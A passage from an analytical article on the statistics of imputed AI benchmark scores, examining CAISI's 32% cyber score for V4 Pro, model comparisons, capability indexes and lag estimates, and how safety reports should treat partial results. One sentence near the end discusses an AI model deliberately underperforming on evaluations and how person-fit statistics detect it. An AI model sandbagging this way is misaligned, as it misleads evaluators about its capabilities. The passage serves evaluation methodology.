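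The ordinary 1PL imputed score already includes this correction if the evaluator estimates ability from the random sample alone, because the fit then makes the predicted number of successes on the sampled tasks equal the actual number. The score stays approximately unbiased even if the difficulties or the shape of the curve are wrong. It loses this protection if the ability estimate also relies on other benchmarks or a strong prior, or if the evaluator chose the tasks for their information instead of at random.

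### Unequal chances of running a task

The full AIPW formula allows some tasks to have a greater chance of selection than others. If π_j is the chance that the evaluator runs task j, the corrected score is

S_c = (1/N) · [ Σ f_j (all tasks) + Σ (y_j − f_j)/π_j (sampled tasks) ].

A task with a 20% chance of selection counts five times, to represent similar tasks that the evaluator didn't run. If every task has the same chance of selection, π_j is n/N and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

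*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this freedom to combine adaptive testing with the correction. The method draws one question at a time, favouring those with uncertain outcomes and those most informative about the new model, and updates its predictions after each answer. Each prediction uses only earlier answers, so the estimate is exactly unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong. In the experiments, the method produced intervals as narrow as those from uniform random sampling with as few as one-fifth of the questions.

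That is the best case, and it relies on data from more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, far more than CAISI's 35 models could provide. The 95% coverage is also only approximate for small samples. Wu and colleagues note that one simple interval with guaranteed coverage would extend 157 percentage points either way even with 1,200 questions, too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 100%.

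Weighting can't correct for tasks that had no chance of being selected. In the original invented example, the selection probability π_j is zero for the 95 hardest tasks, so the estimate for those tasks depends on IRT alone. Timeouts cause a related problem even in a random sample, because the evaluator doesn't know each task's chance of producing a result.

If CAISI drew V4 Pro's tasks at random, got a result on each one and estimated its ability from those results alone, the protection described above applies to the 32%, and errors in the 1PL model should matter little. If it estimated ability from the fit across all five domains, a weakness specific to cyber tasks could still bias the score. CAISI could check this by publishing the plain average on the attempted tasks next to the imputed score.

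## What happens to the uncertainty when models are compared?

A standard error next to V4 Pro's 32% would not by itself tell readers whether GLM-5.2, at 39.3%, is really ahead. Both scores contain errors, and the error in the gap depends on how those errors are related:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the errors tend to push both scores in the same direction. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the gap between the scores has a standard error of 4.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points. If the two errors were always equal, the gap would be exact.

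### Errors that two imputed scores share

Suppose a second model attempts the same 60 tasks in the invented example and solves 40, while the first model solved 35. The second model's estimated ability is about 0.5, and its imputed score is 42%, 7 points higher than the first model's.

Neither model attempted any of the 95 hardest tasks, so both scores depend on the estimate that those tasks have a difficulty of 3 logits. If the real difficulty is 2, the first model's score is 2.4 points too low and the second model's is 3.6 points too low. Most of the error cancels when the scores are compared, and the gap between them is 1.2 points too small.

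Now suppose the evaluator runs the second model on all 285 tasks. That model's score no longer depends on difficulty estimates, so it has no matching error to cancel the first model's, and its lead looks 2.4 points larger than it is. CAISI's table has this problem because V4 Pro's score is imputed and the others are measured.

Running the second model in full, rather than imputing both scores, reduces the uncertainty in the gap by far more than the lost cancellation of shared errors adds. The errors in ability and the luck on missing tasks are separate for each model, so they don't cancel. As predictions of one full run, the two imputed scores have standard errors of 3.6 and 4.0 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 5.4. Running the second model in full lowers the gap's standard error to 3.6.

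### Comparing models on the tasks that both ran

A paired comparison looks at each task that both models attempted and asks which of them solved it. The second model's results on the 60 tasks might look like this:

| | Second model solved it | Second model failed |
|---|---|---|
| First model solved it | 26 | 9 |
| First model failed | 14 | 11 |

Only the 23 tasks on which the models differ affect the gap. If b is the number that only the first model solved, c the number that only the second solved, and n the number of shared tasks, then

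gap = (c − b)/n, with SE = √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n.

Here the gap is 5 tasks out of 60, or 8.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.9. Treating the two percentages as independent would give a standard error of 8.8. Either way, 60 tasks are too few to show which model is better.

Pairing helps more when the tasks vary widely in difficulty. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both models' scores, and a paired comparison removes that shared effect. If both models ran all 285 tasks, treating their errors as independent would give their expected gap of 7.5 points a standard error of 4.1 points, while pairing would give it one of 3.2 points. With pairing, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.8.

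GLM-5.2 has a score on all 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, so CAISI could compare it with V4 Pro without imputation by using only the challenges that V4 Pro attempted. The result would apply only to those challenges, and it would still be biased towards V4 Pro if timeouts had removed some that V4 Pro would probably have failed.

### Two comparisons from CAISI's tables

CAISI's July table puts GLM-5.2 at 39.3 ± 2.9 and V4 Pro at 32, a gap of 7.3 points. The table below shows what the gap would be worth for three possible errors in the imputed score, assuming that the two models' errors are independent:

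| Standard error of the 32% | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | −0.6 to 15.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.3 | −4.0 to 18.6 |
| 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.9 | −7.9 to 22.5 |

The first row is roughly the error V4 Pro would have if it had attempted every task, and the last row is the error for 30 random tasks on the invented benchmark. None of the gaps reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

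The first row depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. The models faced the same benchmark, so the choice of tasks tends to raise or lower their scores together. If pairing the results by task cut the standard error by a fifth, as it does on the invented benchmark, a gap of 7.3 points between two complete runs would be about 2.3 standard errors. Readers can't check this because only CAISI has the task results.

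Separate tests also suggest that GLM-5.2 is ahead of V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro comparable to the older Opus 4.5. These results make the order in CAISI's table more believable than the imputed score alone does.

Uncertainty in the imputed scores matters little when the gap between two models is large. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 38.5 points, which would be about five standard errors even if the imputed score had a standard error of 7.2. The tie between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is much less informative, because either model could be ahead by nearly 8 points if each score has a standard error of 2.8 and the errors are independent.

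The second comparison uses the overall ratings from CAISI's May evaluation, 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. These are 95% intervals, and if the errors are independent their half-widths combine in the same way as standard errors:

√(28² + 46²) = 54.

The gap is therefore 51 ± 54 points, and zero is just inside the interval. At the upper end, a 105-point lead would give V4 Pro about 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a given task. CAISI calls the two ratings similar and uses GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for its cost comparison. That seems fair, but the ratings don't establish that the models are equally capable.

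A correlation of only 0.12 between the errors in the two ratings would narrow the interval for their difference enough to exclude zero. Some correlation is likely because one fit produced both ratings. Its size depends on the shared task difficulties and on how CAISI fixed the zero point of its scale, and CAISI reports neither.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the ratings differ. If GPT-5.4 mini's rating had been 740, the intervals would still have overlapped by 14 points, even though the interval for the gap, 60 ± 54, would have excluded zero.

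### When one model lacks a whole benchmark

Missing benchmarks can change what a comparison measures. On cyber, GLM-5.2 has 21.4% on ExploitBench and 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, an average of 30%. V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score, so its average is just its imputed 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Averaging the available scores would put V4 Pro ahead, although GLM-5.2 leads on the only current cyber benchmark for which both have a score.

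IRT avoids this mistake by accounting for the difficulty of ExploitBench, but it assumes that V4 Pro's ability there is the same as on the tasks it attempted. The same assumption affects the 51-point gap. V4 Pro's rating includes its 46% on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract-reasoning benchmark, while GPT-5.4 mini has no score on it. Abstract reasoning carries a fifth of the weight in the fit. If GPT-5.4 mini were 200 points weaker at it than at everything else, a result on ARC-AGI-2 could lower its overall rating by roughly 40 points and nearly double V4 Pro's lead. An interval of ±46 allows for having fewer results, but probably not for a model being much weaker at some kinds of task than at others.

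The safest check is to compare models only on benchmarks that both have completed. For GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, that leaves seven of the nine benchmarks in the July table, and the two models' scores differ by no more than 2.1 points on any of them. The gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which depends on an imputed score, is 7.3 points, more than three times as large as any of those.

Comparing scores from different reports requires even more caution. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench in July, but its later joint test with AISI gave 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The difference is more than three times the published standard error. A change in the test setup could explain it, and neither a standard error nor an IRT interval would account for such a change.

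### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index has far more missing scores than CAISI's fit. It began with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) for comparing models released years apart. Few models have taken the same tests, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

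The index uses a 2PL-like formula with benchmarks in place of tasks:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (D_b = 145.4) but different slopes (α_b). A model's capability (C_m) must rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and by about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

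The formula can predict a score on a benchmark that a model never took, but on a steep benchmark a small error in the model's estimated capability produces a large error in the predicted score. If a model's capability is between 148 and 159, its predicted score on ARC-AGI is between 63% and 95%. This is another reason to leave the cells for untaken benchmarks empty, as CAISI does.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. Their error bars showed how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. These bars measure sensitivity and have no fixed chance of containing the true value.

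Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit instead, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2σ_b √( μ(1 − μ) ),

where σ_b is the noise of that benchmark at an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks near 0 and 100%, where scores have less room to vary. The priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, and the fit uses no information about release dates or computing power.

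A model enters the index only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is, since very different models can all score close to 100%. Once a model qualifies, the index uses those scores too. The published figure is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These intervals aren't directly comparable with CAISI's 95% intervals, which would be wider for the same data.

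The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI rescales every set of plausible values to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. These two models therefore have no interval, and their uncertainty becomes part of every other model's interval, which describes that model's position relative to these two. A reader can use a model's own interval to compare it with GPT-5, but comparing two other models requires the joint draws.

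Epoch AI (2026) shows how much difference this makes in its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, which used an earlier version of the fit. Epoch AI generated many resampled sets of benchmark scores, refitted the index to each one and compared models within the same refit, so that shared errors cancelled. The average gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model from January to May was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The intervals for individual models were wider, at 148.4 to 159.3 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 155.4 to 165.8 for the closed GPT-5.5, and they overlapped by almost 4 points. Averaging over several months may partly explain why the interval for the gap was narrower, but the individual intervals would have been a poor guide to the gap.

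### Benchmark averages and single tasks

CAISI's fit uses a result for each task, while Epoch AI's uses one score for each benchmark. This makes Epoch AI's index much broader, because many developers publish only averages. But the index can't fill in part of a benchmark, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, because that requires knowing which tasks are missing and how hard they are, and an average doesn't include that information.

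Benchmark averages also have a weighting problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the results would be the same. CAISI's equal weighting of domains and benchmarks limits this problem but doesn't remove it. If someone split one of a domain's two benchmarks, that benchmark's share of the domain would rise from a half to two thirds, but the domain's share of the fit wouldn't change.

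Test conditions also vary more in Epoch AI's data than in CAISI's. Some of Epoch AI's scores come from its own tests and others from outside sources, which don't always use the same agent software for every model. CAISI runs all the models itself with the same software and budgets. For a close comparison between two models, this control probably matters more than a longer list of benchmarks.

### From ability to a lag in months

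CAISI's best-known result for V4 Pro is that it lags the American frontier by about eight months. The calculation has three stages, and each adds some error. CAISI first estimates every model's ability. It then fits a straight line through the abilities of the frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country. Finally, it measures the lag as the time between the date when the American line passed a model's ability and that model's release date.

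If the line rises by b points a month and passes the model's ability θ at date t*, the standard error of the lag is approximately

SE(lag) ≈ √( SE(θ)² + SE(line at t*)² ) / b,

assuming that errors in the ability and in the line are independent. CAISI doesn't state b, so take an invented line that rises by 50 points a month and stands 400 points above a new model on its release date. The lag is eight months. If the model's rating has a standard error of 14 points, like V4 Pro's, and the line has one of 30, the lag has a standard error of 0.7 months and a 95% interval of about 6.7 to 9.3 months. Most of this comes from the line.

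Gaps in V4 Pro's cyber results would change the overall lag only slightly. A bias of 0.4 logits, the size of the timeout effect calculated earlier, is 70 points on CAISI's scale. Cyber has a fifth of the weight in the May fit, so the overall rating might move by 14 points, or about 0.3 months on the invented line. A lag based on cyber alone would change much more.

In its July report, CAISI draws a Working–Hotelling band around each trend line. The band at date t is

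line(t) ± √(2F) · s · √( 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t_i − t̄)² ),

where n is the number of frontier models, t_i are their release dates with average t̄, s is the typical scatter around the line, and F is the 95% point of an F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight models, √(2F) is 3.2. An interval for the line at a single date would use 2.4. The band is wider because it covers the entire line at once, so CAISI can reject any straight trend that leaves it at any point.

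The band does not cover the eight-month lag, for which CAISI gives no interval. The band also assumes that progress follows a straight line and that the frontier models scatter around it independently. Errors in one model's estimated ability add to this scatter, so the band partly includes them, but errors in the difficulty estimates that models share can bend or tilt the whole line without adding scatter. The frontier rule introduces a small bias, since a model whose ability is overestimated by chance is more likely to count as a new record. No band around a line can include the effect of choosing different benchmarks.

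Unlike a gap in points, a lag in months can be compared across indexes whose points mean different things. Stretching the ability scale by 10% would increase both the gap and the slope by 10%, so the number of months wouldn't change.

### Why an imputed score should stay out of the fit

Filling in V4 Pro's row of the response matrix with the imputed 32% and refitting before the next comparison makes the model's ability estimate look more certain than it is, as the earlier calculation for a single model showed.

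Treating predicted scores as observed ones can make a comparison look much more certain than it is. In the invented example, the two models' abilities differ by about 0.5 logits, with a standard error of 0.42 from the 60 tasks they attempted, so the gap is 1.2 standard errors. Filling in both rows with predictions and refitting would reduce the standard error to 0.22. The gap would then be 2.3 standard errors and look significant, even though neither model had attempted any more tasks.

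Feeding predictions back into the fit can also hide differences between a model's abilities. If the predictions for cyber tasks came from mathematics results, they would count as evidence that the model is as good at cyber as at mathematics.

An index built from benchmark averages is especially easy to contaminate this way, because an imputed percentage looks just like a measured one. In CAISI's July table as printed, before any adjustment for guessing, V4 Pro has only three measured scores between 10% and 90%. Under a rule like Epoch AI's, counting the imputed 32% as a fourth would qualify the model for the index. CAISI doesn't say explicitly that it left the missing cells empty when it estimated V4 Pro's ability, though standard IRT software would do so.

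### Objections to the choice of benchmarks

Critics of the eight-month lag estimate have mostly attacked CAISI's benchmarks rather than its statistics. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language article on takoekino.pro, collects several objections. One is that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the result, because two of the nine benchmarks are closed and the gap is largest on those two. The article also quotes a pseudonymous developer who denies that there is any gap.

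The first objection is partly right. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than 7 on any other benchmark. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public. The article also counts CTF-Archive-Diamond as closed, but CAISI describes it as public, so the largest gap is on a benchmark that others can run.

CAISI responds to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on the results. If so, it can't have dropped tests because V4 Pro did well on them, but a suite fixed in advance can still happen to suit some models better than others. CAISI also chose to weight five domains equally, and a user who only needs help with mathematics would see a much smaller gap.

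The benchmark suite has also changed. Abstract reasoning was a separate domain in May, but the July report doesn't list ARC-AGI-2 among its 15 capability benchmarks. Dropping a test on which V4 Pro was far behind would presumably reduce its measured lag, so the overall lags in the two reports aren't strictly comparable.

Private tests are worth including because developers can tune their models to public ones, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds similar trends on public and private benchmarks but estimates that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that results can overstate the gap, because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting V4 Pro itself and reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

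Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because that hides which capabilities the models have. V4 Pro's uneven results support him, since the eight-month gap is an average that doesn't describe its mathematics or cyber ability very well.

### Why other estimates are shorter

AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates, without fitting an IRT model or a trend line.

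On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In one with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

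Matching has its own uncertainty. With 70 tasks, a success rate near 50% can have a standard error of up to 6 points, and several closed models may fall within that distance. The answer also depends on when companies happened to release their models.

For its overall estimate in May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When it required the open-weight model's estimated capability to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. Under the first rule, noisier data shorten the lag because fewer differences are significant. CAISI's eight-month figure is based on the estimates themselves, without a significance test, so Epoch AI's six months is the fairer comparison.

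yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and counts back to the first closed model with at least the same score. GLM-5.2 comes out only 3.4 months behind. In October, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the index for cyber alone.

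| Estimate | Models compared | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Chinese and American | IRT on 16 benchmarks in five domains | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Open and closed | Capabilities index, average since January | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| AISI, July | Open and closed | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
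| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing lags for two different models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which were released about two months apart. CAISI's results imply shorter lags for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and in cyber with Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI's short tasks gave the same cyber match. The two institutes therefore agree about GLM-5.2 in cyber, even though one used IRT and the other compared success rates.

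Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, both because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because closed developers don't always release their best models. The gap may also be growing again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could reach nine months, citing tighter export controls and new defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The nine-month figure is a projection from those pressures, whereas the lags in the table come from test results.

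## When should a safety report rely on an imputed score?

A safety report can use an imputed score to describe a trend, rank models, decide whether a model needs more testing, or rule out a dangerous capability. A score that is good enough to describe a trend may be far too uncertain to rule out a dangerous capability.

Imputation errors have little effect on a trend line, because the line draws on many models and a gap in one domain barely changes a model's overall rating. In the earlier calculation, a bias of 70 points in a cyber rating changed V4 Pro's overall lag by about 0.3 months. Errors matter more if most of the imputed scores belong to the newest models, since the points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope.

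Two models can be ranked only if the gap between their scores is large compared with the combined error of those scores. V4 Pro's score of 32% is precise enough to rank it below GPT-5.5, but not to rank it above or below GPT-5.4 mini.

Imputed scores are suitable for deciding to test a model further, because the next tests can correct a mistake. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that, in a group of 134 models, a 40-task test could distinguish 99.5% of all pairs on at least one of eight benchmarks. An auditor could use such a test as a first check for signs that a company has changed the model behind its service, and then investigate properly.

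### Why 35% can't rule out 40%

Ruling out a capability is different, because a report that clears a model usually ends the testing. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that would score 40% or more on a full run of the invented benchmark. The imputed score is 35%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Only a higher score would change the decision, so the evaluator needs a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate:

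35 + 1.645 × 3.6 = 41%.

The bound is above 40%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model would reach the threshold. If a full run would really give 40%, an estimate of 35% or less would still turn up about one time in twelve. This calculation also treats the difficulties as exact and the 1PL model as correct. Other assumptions from earlier sections raise the bound:

| Assumption | Estimate | Upper bound |
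|---|---|---|
| Exact difficulties and a correct 1PL model | 35% | 41% |
| Related tasks in clusters of five | 35% | 43% |
| The policy covers all tasks of this kind, not just these 285 | 35% | 43% |
| The odds of success on the missing tasks are 1.5 times the prediction | 39% | 46% |
| No assumption about the missing tasks | None | 91% |

Results on about 100 random tasks from this benchmark would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points, which would lower the first bound to 40% if the estimate stayed at 35%. More results wouldn't correct a bias from timeouts, though, and that bias could hide the successes that matter most in a safety report.

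It is much easier to show that a model has a capability. If the policy depends on whether a model can write a working exploit at all, one verified success is enough to show that it can, regardless of its results on the other 284 tasks.

### Strengths that general ability misses

The percentage may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose ten of the 95 hardest tasks depend on the same exploitation technique, and the AI model has mastered it and would solve nine of them. At an ability of 0, the 1PL model predicts an average of about 0.5 successes across the ten tasks and a chance of about 1 in 20,000 of solving five or more. The AI model attempted none of the hardest tasks, so its results contain no evidence of this skill.

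The full score would be 38%, which is inside the 95% interval of 28% to 42%. So an evaluator could impute the score quite accurately and still miss the most important fact about the model.

Running only a few of the hardest tasks is of limited help. If the model attempted 20 of the 95 hardest tasks, chosen at random, and failed them all, the evaluator still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it would solve 11 of the 95. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should run all of the hardest tasks and save money by skipping some of the easier ones.

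An average score can hide a large difference in capability, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an exploit, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

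On the institutes' simulated network attack, the average understated how far Kimi K3 could get. The model reached step 17 of 32 on average, which suggests that it falls well short of a complete attack, but it finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

A score imputed from general ability can also understate a model's ability across a whole domain. This would happen with GLM-5.2 in cyber, where CAISI matched it with a newer US model than it did overall.

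### Evidence from safety benchmarks

Two studies have used IRT to make safety benchmarks much shorter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated each model's ability on eight benchmarks and looked for common dimensions. One dimension explained 47% of the differences between models. Three dimensions, which the paper named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

A single safety score would hide a conflict between some of these benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both give higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests, and abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. Both had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. An evaluator who assumed one safety ability for both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would probably predict a high OR-Bench-Hard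 score for a model that refused most HarmBench requests, when such models tended to score low.

The researchers then built a 25-question test for each dimension, using three quarters of the models, and tried it on the rest. The 75 questions make up less than 2% of the suite. Compared with random sets of the same size, the selected questions reduced error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. Ten adaptively chosen questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones on three of the eight benchmarks. But with 50 questions, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight.

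The size of the remaining errors is less clear. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives 0.041 to 0.065 for the three short tests and describes its measure as recovery of the full score, which would mean errors of roughly 4 to 6.5 percentage points. The researchers' online summary instead puts the estimates within about 5% of a standard deviation, which would probably be a much smaller error. The difference would matter to anyone comparing a score with a threshold.

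*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and measured how well it ranked ten held-out models, averaged over many random splits. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 adversarial prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. With about 50 prompts, the two methods did equally well.

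The other benchmarks were less favourable to adaptive selection. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

These results provide little evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Most of the benchmarks measure how a model responds to a request, not what it can do. WMDP-Bio comes closest to a capability test, with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. The adaptive method needed 78 of them to reach a rank correlation of 0.90. But answering biology questions is very different from completing a long laboratory or hacking task, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agentic tests to future research. Ranking ten models correctly also doesn't show that any of them is below a threshold.

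Both studies dropped questions with little or no variation between models. This makes sense for a ranking, because a question that every model fails doesn't help rank them. On a test of dangerous capability, however, the tasks that no model has solved yet are the most important to track, because a shortened test without them couldn't detect the first model to solve one.

The larger study also warns that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's scores without showing that those scores predict safety in deployment. It predicts that future models will need a new calibration.

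If a model deliberately underperforms on the tasks it attempts, its predicted scores on the missing tasks will also be lower. Person-fit statistics are better at detecting this when the model underperforms on only some tasks than when it does so uniformly.

### How reports from 2026 treat incomplete results

The two institutes that evaluated Kimi K3 disclosed what its cyber rating was based on, why they had done so little testing, and how this affected the interval. CAISI took part in that evaluation and in V4 Pro's, but it disclosed much less about V4 Pro's 32%.

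Another option is to report a lower bound. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an outside test of automated AI research in which the model had too little time to run many experiments. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning task, and Anthropic presents the results as a lower bound. This seems a good way to report a partial run, because a lower bound doesn't imply that the model lacks a capability.

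Even a complete test may be inconclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Anthropic has also used an IRT-based index to assess a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold covers automated AI research, and part of the assessment is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. To look for a change in pace, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted two straight lines to its frontier models' ratings over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and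 4.3, depending on where it placed the break between the lines.

The index can rate a model from any subset of the benchmarks, but the error bars are wider when there are fewer results. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its rating was quite uncertain. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

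The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic obtained them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of such refits is only about half the true standard error, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. The same is probably roughly true of the index.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on its experience using the model in daily work, where Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing its researchers. It also interviewed the people behind the recent gains, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Because the index is such an uncertain estimate, it was sensible for Anthropic to use it to identify the question and to use other evidence to answer it.

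That other evidence can also be limited. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's case for the earlier Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests. Even an index with wide error bars may still add useful evidence to a survey that small.

### Conditions for trusting an imputed score

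A report can reasonably use an imputed score for a trend or a ranking under these conditions:

- The evaluator chose the tasks at random or by recorded difficulty. Timeouts and refusals can remove mostly successes or mostly failures, and the remaining results don't show which.
- The ability estimate comes from the same benchmark, or at least the same domain. Strength in mathematics can otherwise inflate a cyber score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* avoids this problem with a separate index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.
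- The attempted tasks cover the full range of difficulty. If the model has attempted no hard tasks, its results can't show that the predictions for hard tasks are wrong.
- Some calibration models are at least as strong as the new one. With a stronger model, IRT can lose its advantage over a plain average.
- The evaluator has made a serious effort to get the model's best performance. A poor setup lowers the scores on the attempted tasks, and imputation extends the loss to the missing ones. CAISI ran its mathematics tests for the GLM-5.2 report with a prompt from Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.
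- The method has accurately predicted hidden results for similar models with similar gaps. The standard error from the IRT formula is no help if the formula itself is wrong.

To rule out a dangerous capability, the evaluator should also run all of the hardest tasks. The upper bound on the score should stay below the threshold under every plausible assumption about the tasks that were not run. Running every task will often be easier than meeting these conditions.

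### What should CAISI publish with the 32%?

NIST wants evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical models. For an imputed score, a reader needs at least the following facts:

| Fact | Why the reader needs it | What CAISI gives for V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks attempted and solved | It sets the range that requires no assumptions | Nothing |
| How the evaluator chose the tasks | Random choice protects against a wrong IRT curve | Nothing |
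| Why the other results are missing | Some causes bias the score | Nothing |
| Source of the ability estimate | Results from other domains can distort it | Not stated for the imputed score |
| Interval | No comparison is possible without one | None |
| Hold-out error for similar models | It shows whether the interval is wide enough | No figures |
| Score under other assumptions | It shows how much depends on the method | None |

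CAISI's footnote about imputation is important, but it contains none of these facts.

The missing facts would fit in a short note. For the invented example, the evaluator could write that the model attempted 60 of 285 tasks, chosen by difficulty, and solved 35, and that the ability estimate comes from those 60 results alone. The imputed score is 35%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 42%. Halving or doubling the odds of success on the missing tasks changes the score to 28% or 43%, and with no assumptions about those tasks, it could be anywhere from 12% to 91%. The evaluator would then need to add only the error from a hold-out test.

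CAISI doesn't use the 32% to rule out a capability, and nobody else should without these facts. Suppose a policy set a limit of 40% on a full run of CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the errors were the same as on the invented benchmark, the upper bound for V4 Pro would be 43%, above the limit, if it had attempted 30 random tasks, but 36%, below the limit, if it had attempted 120. The published score would be 32% either way. It is more useful as a rough description of V4 Pro's cyber ability.

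### Should the evaluator impute the score or leave the cell blank?

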